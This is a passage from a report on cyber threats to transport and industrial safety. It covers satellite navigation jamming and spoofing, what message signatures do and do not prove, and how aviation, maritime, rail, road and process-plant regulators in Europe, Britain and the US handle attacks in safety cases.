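An attacker may also trigger the degraded mode on purpose. Anyone who can block a city's mobile network could send every drone to its landing site at once, so the operator has to assess that case. When the link returns, the drone should discard the backlog of messages and wait for a steady run of good ones before resuming its flight.

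### What a signature proves

The sender signs a message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this message. The CAA gives the example of a service in U-space, the European system for managing drone traffic, that accepts an operator's position reports only if they are signed, timestamped and recent. These checks stop someone without the key from inventing a drone, altering a drone's reported position or resending old reports.

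These checks don't show that the position is true. If an aircraft's navigation receiver is wrong, the aircraft can sign a false position and send it on time, and the message will pass every check. In the drone example, a position that puts the aircraft 500 m too far away exceeds the 480 m margin, even if the message arrives instantly. Someone unauthorised may also have the signing key, or an insider may misuse it, much as Boden used the Maroochy system's own commands.

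Part of the confusion comes from the word "integrity". In its 2024 guidance, the CAA used it to mean that data are complete and unmodified, which a signature can help to show. The 2026 definition adds that the data are accurate, which requires other evidence about the world. For instance, the CAA suggests that a ground operator's system might assign little trust to outside advice until it has validated the advice locally.

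### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is probably the most widely shared data feed in transport, and people interfere with it every day. A receiver works out its position and the time from faint radio signals from GPS or similar satellites. Jamming drowns out these signals, an attack on availability that leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing defeats authenticity by imitating the signals, so the receiver calculates a false position or time, and everything else calculated from the signals is inaccurate too.

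EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, explains that no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Crews usually notice jamming at once, but spoofing can take longer to detect, so the agency considers it the greater safety risk.

The bulletin and *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, list many affected functions. The table shows some of them, along with two from shipping.

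| Function | What it takes from the satellites | What interference can do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of terrain ahead | Position | Cause false "pull up" calls, or suppress real ones |
| Broadcasting an aircraft's position (ADS-B) | Position | Stop the broadcast, or make it false |
| Text messages between pilots and controllers | Time | Make equipment discard messages |
| Warning that an aircraft may overrun the runway | Position | Disable the warning |
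| Electronic chart on a ship | Position | Show the ship in the wrong place |
| Broadcasting a ship's position (AIS) | Position | Give other ships a false track |

Some of these effects combine. False terrain warnings have led crews to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control, and EASA notes that a "pull up" call takes priority over alerts about other aircraft. The problem that caused text messages to be discarded could affect the drone too. If satellites set its clock, a spoofer can make good messages look stale by moving the clock forward, or make old messages look fresh by moving it back.

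Interference can continue to affect an aircraft after it leaves the area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner at 900 km/h covers 450 km in that time, so its receiver may still not have recovered when it approaches an airport that has no interference.

### How common the interference is

Data recorded by aircraft give the best long-term picture. IATA counted about 1.5 million losses of GPS signal in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate doubled from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then nearly levelled off at a provisional 57.1 in 2025, which late reports may still raise. The count covers losses from any cause, including solar storms. It is a poor guide to spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may not register a loss of signal.

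Figures for spoofing come mainly from reports. AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks* says that reported spoofing rose 193% compared with 2023, and reported jamming 67%. According to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), quoting *Aviation Week*, EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The same article says the real number is "believed to be 50 times" higher, which is a guess about under-reporting. Trends in reported jamming will also become harder to interpret, because EASA (2026) now advises that airlines needn't report jamming that had no effect on safety, although they should still report all spoofing.

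Regional interference rates can be much higher than the world average. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* describes a report in which Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the UN's aviation agency that they blamed Russia for affecting nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025. More than 27% of flights in the region met interference in April. EASA listed 49 regions of airspace as the most affected in the 30 days to 25 November 2026, and ten of them, including Yangon, Lahore and Sofia, showed signs of spoofing.

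At sea, the worst recent figures come from the Gulf. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships, counted over 600 disruptions in 24 hours on 10 March 2026, during the war in Iran. They affected several hundred vessels and other maritime assets (JMIC, 2026). Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* puts the number of affected ships at roughly 1,100. The ships' broadcasts placed them at airports, inland and over a nuclear power plant. In August, JMIC still described the interference as recurring.

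In July 2026 EASA did not regard the problem as an "unsafe condition" requiring a mandatory directive, though it left open the possibility of issuing one later. Aircraft have other ways to navigate. A shipping accident that involved no attacker shows more clearly what happens when a crew doesn't use such alternatives.

In October 2023 the ferry Marco Polo lost its GPS signal off southern Sweden because of an equipment fault. It drifted off course and ran aground twice, causing a major oil spill. SHK's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the report of Sweden's accident investigators, attributes the groundings to inadequate procedures for navigating without GPS and the bridge crew's reliance on a single navigation method. Jamming could have exposed the same weaknesses. Analysts suspect spoofing in the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia in the Red Sea in May 2025, but Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding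 in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that its owner hasn't publicly confirmed it.

### Protect the feed, cross-check it or remove the dependence

When engineers find that a safety function relies on a vulnerable feed, they can make the feed harder to attack, check it against another source, or redesign the function to work without it. European aviation is trying all three. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference with satellite navigation will persist for the foreseeable future. It aims to use better procedures to contain the threat for at least three years, because nobody can quickly refit every type of aircraft.

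Protection includes antennas that can reject signals from the wrong direction and receivers that recover once they leave the affected area. Receivers can also use several satellite systems at once, but IATA cautions that these receivers cost more and that strong interference can cover all the frequencies together. Messages between computers can be protected with signatures, encryption and restricted access. Protection is often the easiest option to add to an existing system, but it does not help when a legitimate source sends wrong data by mistake.

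Cross-checking can catch that kind of error. EASA advises crews to compare their satellite position with ground radio beacons and satellite time with another clock. EASA itself looks for aircraft whose reported positions imply an impossible speed. This check needs no secret key, but it would miss a slow, plausible drift.

The second source must also be independent of the first, and someone has to compare the two. Marine Link's *Pilotage Concerns Raised After Near Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) describes how the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 m of grounding there in 2022, after one of its three GPS units began giving wrong positions without the pilot or crew knowing. Comparing the three units might have revealed the fault, but it might not reveal spoofing, which can give all three the same false position.

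Removing the dependence protects best against that feed's failures but usually costs the most. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, in 2024 after interference stopped two aircraft from completing their approaches, according to Geoawesome. An airport with a ground-based landing aid can keep operating, but someone has to pay for the equipment, and EASA points out that satellite navigation allows shorter routes and saves fuel. European rules due to apply from 2030 would restrict conventional navigation, and EASA and EUROCONTROL now want to amend them to address the harm this could do.

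Even old equipment may depend on satellite signals in ways that are not obvious. EASA and EUROCONTROL report that severe interference with these signals has disrupted the flights that check the calibration of ground beacons, which are the backup for satellite navigation.

The drone's designers face the same problem. They might add a radio that picks up the light aircraft's ADS-B broadcasts and compare these with the traffic service, which would expose tampering with the service. But if someone is spoofing the satellite signals that the aircraft receives, the broadcasts and the service may both give the same false position. A radar or camera on the drone would provide evidence of the aircraft's position that doesn't depend on the satellites.

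## What aviation, maritime, rail and road authorities require

Transport regulators can address cyberattacks by regulating designs, organisations or both. In aviation, a manufacturer must show that an aircraft design resists attack before the aircraft carries passengers, and an airline must manage the risk for as long as it operates. Most modes of transport now have both kinds of rules, but some of the best-known documents are not binding.

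| Rule | Whom it concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on organisations (Part-IS) | Most aviation organisations and their authorities | Applies in full since 22 February 2026 |
| US proposal on aircraft systems | Designers of airliners, engines and propellers | Published August 2024; still a proposal in July 2026 |
| International Maritime Organization resolution MSC.428(98) | Shipping companies, through their flag states | In effect since 2021 |
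| Classification rules E26 and E27 | New ships and their equipment | Apply to ships contracted since 1 July 2024 |
| US Coast Guard rule | US ships, ports and offshore sites | In force since July 2025, with later deadlines |
| British rail code | Rail companies and suppliers | Guidance |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers | In force since January 2021 |
| British principles for self-driving vehicles | The minister who authorises them | Draft published June 2026 |

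### Aviation in the European Union

EASA started with the aircraft. It says it first dealt with attacks case by case, with each applicant assessing what an attacker could do to the aircraft's systems. In July 2020 it finalised a general requirement that an aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks be "protected from intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could make the aeroplane less safe. Designers must consider the systems separately and in relation to one another, because an intruder may enter through a harmless system and move on to a dangerous one, as the researchers did in the Jeep.

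Even if an aircraft's design is secure, someone can still corrupt work done on the ground. EASA calls the aircraft the last line of defence, as attacks can come through maintenance, industrial systems and suppliers. The EU therefore added Part-IS, which sets rules for how aviation organisations manage information security.

Part-IS consists of two regulations. Regulation 2022/1645, which covers aircraft designers, manufacturers and airport operators, has applied since 16 October 2025. Regulation 2023/203, which covers airlines, maintenance companies, flight schools, air traffic services and drone traffic services, has applied since 22 February 2026 (Papageorgiou, *Part-IS is now fully applicable*, 2026). It also covers the centres that examine pilots' health, presumably because altered medical records could let an unfit pilot fly.

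The later regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023), exempts some small operators, such as those that only fly single-engine propeller aeroplanes with up to five passenger seats on daytime flights in good visibility that start and end at the same airfield. Everyone else must identify and manage information security risks "with potential impact on aviation safety", detect incidents, respond to them and recover. They do this through an information security management system, a documented set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that the organisation keeps reviewing.

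Part-IS covers only information security risks that could affect aviation safety. Altering an airline's maintenance records falls within its scope, while the theft of a customer list is a matter for other laws. An organisation can also ask its authority to exempt it from most of the requirements, but it must demonstrate that it poses no information security risk to aviation safety, either through its own activities or through other organisations. European law thus accepts that some systems, such as a canteen website, can be insecure without affecting safety.

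National authorities and EASA must also run such a management system. They must first list their activities, equipment and data, and the connections through which they and other organisations could expose each other to attack. They then give each risk a level on a scale they have defined in advance, which combines the potential for the threat to occur with the severity of its consequences for safety.

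With a scale of this kind, organisations don't have to put a number on *q*, the probability that an attacker has disabled a safety function. But two organisations may still disagree about whether an attack is "likely" or "unlikely", so the regulation requires an authority to consider what it learns from the organisations it is connected to. That should make the assessments easier to compare, though the organisations might all be wrong in the same way.

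The Commission also tried to avoid making companies do the same work twice. An airline that meets the cybersecurity requirements of its country's aviation security programme counts as complying with Part-IS, but it must still report incidents under Part-IS. This exception makes sense because a safety authority that accepts another regulator's controls still needs to know when they fail.

The rules for the authorities are in the regulation that applied from February 2026, so some companies had to comply four months before their regulators did. EASA's *FAQ n.139292* told companies that they couldn't use this gap as a reason to wait.

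It is also easier to verify that an airline has a management system than that it manages attacks well. For example, an inspector needs less work to confirm that the airline has a risk register and a trained incident team than to judge whether the register includes the attack that could bring down an aircraft. Part-IS has applied in full for less than a year, which is too short to show whether it has made flying safer.

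### The American proposal

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required protection against attacks on new airliners since 2009, but one design at a time. It does this with special conditions, which are rules for a single design that it issues when its general standards don't address a new feature. The first concerned the Boeing 787. According to the FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), these conditions have generally made applicants do three things:

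1. isolate the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access, or protect them against it, whether it comes from inside or outside the aircraft;
2. prevent malicious or accidental changes to the systems needed for safe operation; and
3. set up procedures to keep these protections working.

On 21 August 2024 the FAA proposed replacing this practice with permanent rules for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Applicants would have to identify every way an attack could affect the product, assess how severe the effects would be and how likely someone is to exploit each weakness, and reduce the risks as far as safety requires. The maintenance instructions would have to explain how to preserve the protections, so the rule would also affect future operators.

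The FAA expects its proposed rule to change little about what companies have to do. It wants the rule mainly because separate conditions for each project take time and money, and may become inconsistent with one another and with European requirements. Manufacturers therefore still have to consider attackers, even without a final rule.

The FAA's proposal explicitly requires protection only against weaknesses that could affect the safety of the aeroplane. It therefore doesn't cover the device a flight attendant uses to take card payments, unless that device gives access to something more important. The FAA also left out small aeroplanes and helicopters because it considers their existing rules sufficient, whereas EASA wrote cybersecurity requirements for them.

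A more surprising omission is electromagnetic jamming. The proposed rule covers "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", a term that includes malware and the effects of outside systems but excludes physical attacks, and the FAA classes jamming as a physical attack. An applicant could therefore satisfy the rule without addressing the jamming of satellite navigation, which is probably the most common deliberate interference that airline crews meet. The exclusion has some logic, since securing a computer doesn't stop someone from drowning out a radio signal. But a safety case for the whole flight has to cover jamming somewhere, and an engineer who treats the cybersecurity rule as a complete list of attacks would miss it.

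Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported on 1 June that the FAA had not yet sent a final version of the proposed rule to the White House for review. On the same day the agency published another special condition, for changes by Honeywell to the Boeing 757-200 that may expose the aircraft's systems to outside networks. The condition took effect, although the FAA invited comments on it until 16 July, according to the Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2026). The 757-200 first flew in 1982, so even an old design can come under modern security requirements when someone changes it.

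In mid-July, Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), still described the rule as a proposal. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the special conditions and the proposed rule together matched the main federal and industry practices for reducing cybersecurity risk. It also stated that nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on an aircraft's electronics, but pointed out that the growing number of connections gives attackers more opportunities.

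In American aviation, the FAA is responsible for safety and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) for security. In March 2023 TSA ordered airports and airlines to protect their critical systems against disruption. Three of the 11 companies and organisations that GAO consulted said the order had confused people who thought the FAA was responsible for such requirements. TSA explained in February 2024 that the order didn't cover anything that contributes to an aircraft's airworthiness, and a law passed that year gave the FAA exclusive authority over the cybersecurity of civil aircraft. Airlines must still deal with both agencies, because TSA's order covers their other critical systems.

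GAO's second *Aviation Cybersecurity* report (September 2026) describes another gap in aircraft certification, involving the text messages that pilots exchange with air traffic control and airlines. Limits in authentication, encryption and protocol design let attackers intercept or forge these messages, for instance by sending a pilot a false cancellation of a clearance. An aircraft may display a forged message even when it works exactly as its makers intended. GAO made nine recommendations, including a plan to strengthen authentication, and the Department of Transportation agreed with all of them.

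### The British aviation programme

Part-IS doesn't apply in Britain, which had left the EU before the Commission adopted it. The CAA instead runs an oversight programme that aims for justified confidence that cyber issues pose no unacceptable risk to safety. This aim resembles the top claim of a safety case. Confidence based only on the fact that no aircraft has yet crashed after an attack would be poorly justified, for the same reasons that incident records are nearly useless for estimating *q*.

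The UK government's *Aviation Cyber Security Strategy*, which ran to 2021/22, set out what the government expected of the industry, the regulators and itself. It covered unintended as well as malicious interference. The CAA's *Our Safety Plan* likewise counts reckless and negligent behaviour among the sources of cyber threats. Both documents go beyond what this report means by security, so British "cyber risk" figures may include risks from mistakes.

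The CAA's *Cyber security oversight* divides the oversight process into eight stages. The CAA contacts the organisation, which names the people responsible and lists the systems in scope. An assessment follows, then its verification and a plan to correct any weaknesses. The last two stages are a security programme with a certificate of compliance, and continuing oversight. Listing the systems probably matters most for safety, because any system the organisation leaves out does not go through the later stages.

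One team at the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) oversees cybersecurity for airlines, airports, air traffic management and maintenance. The team belongs to the security directorate, but its mission, according to the CAA's *The Cyber Security Team*, is to improve "safety, security and resilience outcomes", and the CAA's (2024) oversight strategy for 2024–26 describes its role in both safety and security requirements. A single team should spare airlines the confusion that GAO found in the United States, but it doesn't guarantee that the engineers who assess an aircraft's hazards read the cyber specialists' findings. CAP 3254, the CAA's guidance on cloud computing, recommends that connection more directly but doesn't require it.

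### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, made cybersecurity part of an existing safety duty. Its International Safety Management Code, which is compulsory under the main treaty on safety at sea, requires shipping companies to assess the risks to their ships, crews and the environment and to establish safeguards. In June 2017 the IMO's safety committee adopted resolution MSC.428(98), which affirms that a company's safety management system should take cyber risk into account. The resolution encourages governments to ensure that these systems do so by the first annual check of each company's safety documents after 1 January 2021.

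The IMO resolution uses the word "encouraged", so it compels nobody by itself. It has force because the code requires companies to assess all identified risks to their ships, and a company can hardly leave out a risk that the IMO has named. An inspector who finds no mention of cyber risk in the safety management system can treat this as a failure to comply with the code. The resolution also applies to every ship under the code, including thirty-year-old ones. But it contains no technical requirements, so two companies can both satisfy it with very different protection.

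Classification societies, private bodies that make rules for building ships and inspect them, set the technical requirements. Without their certificates, a shipowner would struggle to insure or register a ship. Their international association, whose members cover more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage, issued two cybersecurity requirements for ships contracted for construction since 1 July 2024. E26 applies to the ship as a whole, and E27 applies to each computer-based system that a supplier delivers to the shipyard.

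E26 covers systems, such as propulsion, steering, electrical power, fire detection and ballast, in which a cyber incident could endanger people, the ship or the environment. For these systems, the shipyard and the owner have to identify equipment, protect it, detect incidents, respond and recover. A supplier can remove a system from the scope only by assessing the risk and justifying the exclusion. E27 lists 30 security capabilities for each system in scope and 11 more for any that communicates with an untrusted network.

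These are the most specific maritime rules and the slowest to have an effect. Ships commonly serve for 25 years or more, so most of the fleet will remain outside E26 for many years. On the container ship where CyberOwl found malware, E26 would have required the builder to control the connection between the business computers and the cargo system only if the owner had ordered the ship recently enough.

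The US Coast Guard instead based its rule on cybersecurity in the marine transportation system, published in January 2025, on a port and ship security law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. The rule covers US-flagged ships, port facilities and offshore installations that already need a security plan. Their operators must report cyber incidents, train staff, appoint a cybersecurity officer, assess their systems and submit a cybersecurity plan. Reporting became mandatory when the rule took effect on 16 July 2025, training was due by January 2026, and the officer, assessment and plan are due by July 2027. When it issued the rule, the Coast Guard also asked whether US-flagged ships should have two to five more years to comply.

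The rule aims to prevent a "transportation security incident", a legal term for an event that causes significant loss of life, environmental damage or disruption to transport or the economy. The definition covers safety, but an event that causes only significant economic disruption also counts. A port could therefore meet the rule's aim while spending much of its effort on keeping containers moving, whereas a safety engineer would first want to know which cranes could drop their loads.

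The rule doesn't cover foreign-flagged ships, which make up most of the large ships that call at US ports. The first tanker that the Coast Guard and the FBI boarded in August 2026 flew a foreign flag, so its owner didn't have to write a US cybersecurity plan. Officials could still board it because a country can inspect ships that come to its ports. The ship's flag state was responsible for checking its safety management system.

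Ships without crews on board depend much more on data. On a conventional ship, an officer who distrusts the satellite position can look out of the window, while a remote operator sees only what the sensors and the link deliver. The IMO has been writing a goal-based code for maritime autonomous surface ships, which sets the safety outcome and leaves the designer to show how the ship achieves it. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and bring a compulsory one into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, the code can bind a ship only if its flag state chooses to apply it.

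### Railways

British railways are subject to clear safety law, separate security law, and guidance meant to connect the two. The safety regulations require operators to run a safety management system and to identify new risks whenever they change something. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require some of the same operators to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to secure the systems their services rely on. The Department for Transport (DfT) regulates security, while the Office of Rail and Road enforces safety.

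The rail code of practice for security-informed safety explains that a security weakness can create a safety hazard, so an operator that neglects security may breach its safety duties even though the safety regulations do not mention hackers. NPSA attributes this view to the DfT's guidance on rail cybersecurity, which adds that operators who fail to take reasonable care may be liable for some of the resulting losses. This is one of the clearest links in any transport mode between security and an existing legal duty, but it is an interpretation, and a court might interpret the duty differently.

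The code itself is voluntary. A company that claims to follow it must be able to justify any departure from its recommendations, and following it gives no immunity from the law. Several recommendations go beyond general good management:

- The board remains accountable for safety and security together, even if it delegates the decisions.
- The safety policy defines how much safety risk from attacks the company will accept.
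- Whenever safety and security conflict, staff record the conflict, the decision and the reason.
- The company works out how its claim that the risk is tolerable depends on its assumptions about attackers.

The last of these is the most useful for anyone assessing a safety case. If an operator considers the risk to a signalling system tolerable because only a government could break into it, the assessor can ask what would happen if a criminal group acquired the same skill, and whether the operator would notice.

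Standards impose firmer requirements than the code. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, requires the safety case to explain how IT security threats to safety functions were evaluated and how protection was achieved. Under this standard, a safety case is incomplete without security, and a supplier that wants approval for a new signalling system can't easily avoid the requirement.

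EN 50129 gives little guidance on how to do the security work. The European specification TS 50701 provides that guidance by adapting the IEC 62443 standards to railways. It is meant to keep attacks from reducing the reliability, availability, maintainability and safety of railway systems. NPSA's code cites the 2021 edition, but the European standards body issued a revised one in 2023. The International Electrotechnical Commission used the specification as the basis for an international standard, IEC 63452. A purchaser should name the exact document and edition in the contract, because "compliant with the railway cybersecurity standard" could refer to several documents or editions.

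### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 155 has changed the car industry more than any voluntary guidance did, because a manufacturer can't sell a new model without meeting it where it is compulsory. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 under a 1958 agreement on approving vehicles. The EU made it compulsory for new types of vehicle in July 2022 and for all new vehicles two years later. The United States isn't a party to the agreement and approves vehicles differently, but the Jeep recall showed that a security weakness can lead to a safety recall there without a specific cybersecurity rule.

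Under the regulation, an approval authority first examines the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which covers how the manufacturer finds risks, tests vehicles, deals with suppliers, watches for attacks and responds to them. If satisfied, the authority issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer then applies for approval of each vehicle type. It must show that it has identified the vehicle's critical elements, assessed the risks to them, put protections in place and tested whether they work. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including attacks on the company's servers, the vehicle's communications and software updates.

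This makes the car maker responsible for parts it buys from others. The maker must also report to the authority at least once a year on what its monitoring has found. Drivers have no such duty, which seems right because they can hardly inspect their cars' electronics.

Regulation 155 protects the vehicle's electronics from cyber threats in general, including threats that don't affect safety. Its annex lists the theft of personal data, for example. An approval therefore doesn't show how much of the manufacturer's effort went into securing braking and steering, and a safety engineer who relies on it needs to see the risk assessment that supports it.

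Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane without the driver's attention, requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, and it accepts compliance with Regulation 155 as demonstrating this. This saves one authority from repeating another's work, but it could weaken the safety argument. If the security assessors assumed that a driver would take over after an attack, and the safety assessors assumed that the security approval covered attacks, neither would have examined what happens when an attack disables the cameras while the driver is reading.

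A broader UN regulation on automated driving would also require a safety management system, monitoring of vehicles in service and a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, according to *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation that Britain's Department for Transport published in June. The department expected the regulation, if adopted, to come into force in early 2027. A manufacturer could offer its Regulation 155 approval as evidence in the safety case, but would still have to explain there what the vehicle does when someone gets past the protections.

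The consultation concerns Britain's draft statement of safety principles for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must have particular regard to this statement when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The ten draft principles describe good driving, by the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A vehicle should obey traffic laws, remain under control, anticipate hazards and stay within the limits it was designed for.

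None of the ten principles mentions attack. The department considered a principle on cyber resilience but decided that other parts of the framework would deal with the subject better. Those parts include type approval, conditions attached to each authorisation, and powers to monitor vehicles in use. The department refers readers to a separate call for evidence on them.

The case for this division is reasonable. The principles are meant to support a test of how a vehicle behaves, and an examiner can see whether a car gives way to a cyclist but not whether it would resist hackers. Technical specialists can judge security better during type approval. The principles also aren't a safety case, so leaving attacks out of them doesn't make any manufacturer's safety case incomplete.

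But the chosen standard doesn't transfer well to attacks. Careful human drivers crash one at a time, whereas an attacker could use a software flaw to take control of thousands of automated vehicles at once. The department cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, whose vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Those figures would be the same even if an intruder could have disabled the fleet's brakes, provided that nobody tried. The annual monitoring that the Act requires has the same weakness if it counts only collisions. The department asks whether the principles should cover any of the excluded subjects. Even one sentence requiring the minister to confirm that the security assessment covers the vehicle's safety functions would connect the two decisions.

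### Where the modes differ in substance

The most important difference is whether anyone has to make an argument connecting an attack to a hazard. Railway signalling comes closest to requiring this, because EN 50129 puts the security explanation inside the safety case. Aircraft certification also starts from effects on safety, and reviewers see the applicant's risk assessment. Under Part-IS and the shipping resolution, an organisation is expected to manage such risks, but it can do so without writing down why a particular aircraft or ship is safe. Approval under Regulation 155 covers security as a whole, and someone else has to draw the conclusion about safety.

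The rules also differ in how they treat existing equipment. An airline or shipping company must manage the risk to its whole fleet, whatever the age of the aircraft or ships. E26 and Regulation 155 cover new products, so they don't require changes to a twenty-year-old ship or car. The ship's owner must still consider its weaknesses, but the car's owner has no such duty and usually couldn't do much about them.

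The authorities also hold different companies responsible. A car maker is responsible for its suppliers and must keep monitoring its vehicles after selling them. A British train operator must obtain assurance from suppliers that aren't bound by the safety regulations, and how much it gets depends on its bargaining power. European aviation rules place duties on designers, maintainers and operators. This leaves fewer gaps, but it creates many boundaries between companies where each may assume that another has dealt with a threat.

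Regulators differ in which incidents they require companies to report. A European airline has to report an incident that could affect aviation safety, while an American port has to report cyber incidents under security law. The rules also cover different attacks. The proposed American rule on aircraft design excludes jamming of satellite receivers, but a shipping company's safety management system has to deal with it as a risk to navigation, even though the physical act is the same. A company that runs both ships and aircraft can therefore use one list of attacks for all its safety cases only if the list is wider than any one rule requires.

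## What authorities for industrial plants, nuclear sites, machinery and medical devices require

The British regulator for chemical plants interprets the law on major accidents as covering accidents that attackers cause, although no British law deals specifically with cyberattacks on these plants. Nuclear regulators added computer security to rules that already covered physical security. EU and US lawmakers have added protection against attack to the laws on what manufacturers may sell. The approach affects who has to do the security work and whether anyone has to explain how an attack could lead to a hazard.

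### Process plants

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, recommends a security threat analysis if engineers find that a malevolent action is reasonably foreseeable. IEC 61511, the version for process plants such as refineries, is stricter. Clause 8.2.4 of its second edition, published in 2016, requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system in every case. The company must:

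1. list the equipment that the assessment covers, such as the safety system and anything connected to it;
2. describe the threats that could exploit weaknesses, in each phase from design to maintenance;
3. describe what could result and how likely it is; and
4. decide what further risk reduction the system needs, and record the measures taken.

A later clause requires a design that can withstand the risks identified in this assessment.

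For the petrol tank, the assessment would include the computer that engineers use to change the level limit. It might leave out the filling pump's controls if they are not connected to the safety system, even though an attacker could use them to start overfilling the tank. The clause also requires a likelihood, which in effect means estimating *q*.

An IEC standard binds a company only through a law, a regulator or a contract. In Britain the regulator is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Purewal (2017), in slides on HSE's approach, described the second edition of IEC 61511 as HSE's benchmark for safety instrumented systems. The law behind this benchmark is the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH), which apply to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Operators must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and those with the largest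 quantities must also send the regulator a safety report, in effect a safety case for the site. COMAH counts as health and safety law, according to *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, a government policy paper updated in April 2026. In England the Environment Agency enforces it jointly with HSE or the nuclear regulator.

HSE reasons that preventing a major accident often depends on control equipment, which is commonly programmable and so may be vulnerable to cyber threats. It concludes that cybersecurity is "part of the overall safety of plant and equipment" that relies on such systems. This is close to the third reading of the slogan, that a system's safety is limited by the security of what it depends on. HSE therefore leaves information on corporate networks out of the topic. But it includes accidental threats to control systems, so an HSE inspector can treat a botched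 software update as a cybersecurity matter even if nobody meant any harm.

In March 2017 HSE published OG86, guidance for its inspectors on what to expect of a site's cybersecurity. Operators could use it too. Butcher (2019), in another set of HSE slides, wrote that inspectors needed a consistent benchmark while parts of the IEC 62443 standards were new or unfinished. Butcher added that regulating every computer on a site would be disproportionate, so HSE concentrates on those directly relevant to major hazards or essential services. HSE tested the guidance in inspections between November 2017 and May 2018.

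HSE is replacing OG86 with IEC 62443 as its benchmark. Evans and Buttrick (2025), two of its principal specialist inspectors, described the move as "a change in regulatory benchmark" in *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443*, presented at a conference in London that October.

The start date and scope of the change are less certain. Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), a white paper from an engineering company, gives 1 April 2026 and limits the change to "Tier one COMAH sites" that need enhanced security. It is dated February 2026, but a later page refers to the April deadline as past. COMAH divides sites into upper and lower tiers, so "Tier one" may mean the upper tier or some other ranking. HSE's undated web page on the subject presents OG86 as its guidance and doesn't list IEC 62443 among the technical standards. In September, exida's *OG-0086 is being phased out* (2026),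 a webinar notice, still described the transition as under way. Both companies have a commercial interest in the change, so an operator should ask its inspector which benchmark applies to its site.

The operator's legal duty is the same under either benchmark, but the inspector compares the site with different good practice. Capula describes OG86 as a mixture of practical engineering steps and the basic level of a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre. IEC 62443 is much larger, with separate parts on running a security programme, dividing a plant into zones with similar security needs, what each system must be able to do, and how suppliers should develop and maintain their products. The parts on suppliers are probably the most useful addition, because an operator held responsible for an accident has usually bought its controllers from another company.

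Capula also says that operators will have to trace each hazard to the attacks that could cause it, and then to the controls and the evidence that they work. That would be a real improvement in a safety report, but using the new standard doesn't guarantee it. As Purewal pointed out, IEC 62443 is not limited to functional safety, so a company could use it to give the most protection to the equipment that earns the most money. The inspector still has to check that the company ranked its systems by the harm they could do.

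In a paper for an Institution of Chemical Engineers conference, Allen describes growing interest in analysing plant data to deal with unwanted shutdowns. This gives companies a reason to link safety controllers to the servers that collect the data, but Allen warns that doing so exposes the controllers to new threats.

Norway's offshore industry has its own baseline, Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines on cyber security baseline requirements for Operational Technology (OT) systems* (2026). The guidelines date from 2007 and reached their seventh revision on 1 June. The trade association's cybersecurity specialists and its health, safety and environment managers both support them, which is a good sign because the two professions usually work separately.

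British energy companies may also come under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, the security law that applies to some railways. According to the *Energy sector cyber security strategy* (2026), the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero regulates oil and upstream gas under these rules, and shares regulation of electricity and downstream gas with Ofgem, the energy regulator. The rules apply only to the most critical operators. A bill to amend them entered Parliament in November 2025, and the government was still proposing amendments the following October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The UK Parliament website says the bill concerns systems that support "essential activities".

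COMAH deals with hazardous activities and the NIS Regulations with essential ones. A small chlorine plant might endanger thousands of neighbours without providing any service that the NIS Regulations cover. Where both laws apply, their aims can conflict. If the level readings at a fuel terminal begin to look suspicious, shutting the inlet valve prevents a spill, which is COMAH's purpose, but it also interrupts the fuel supply, which the NIS Regulations are meant to protect.

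### Nuclear sites

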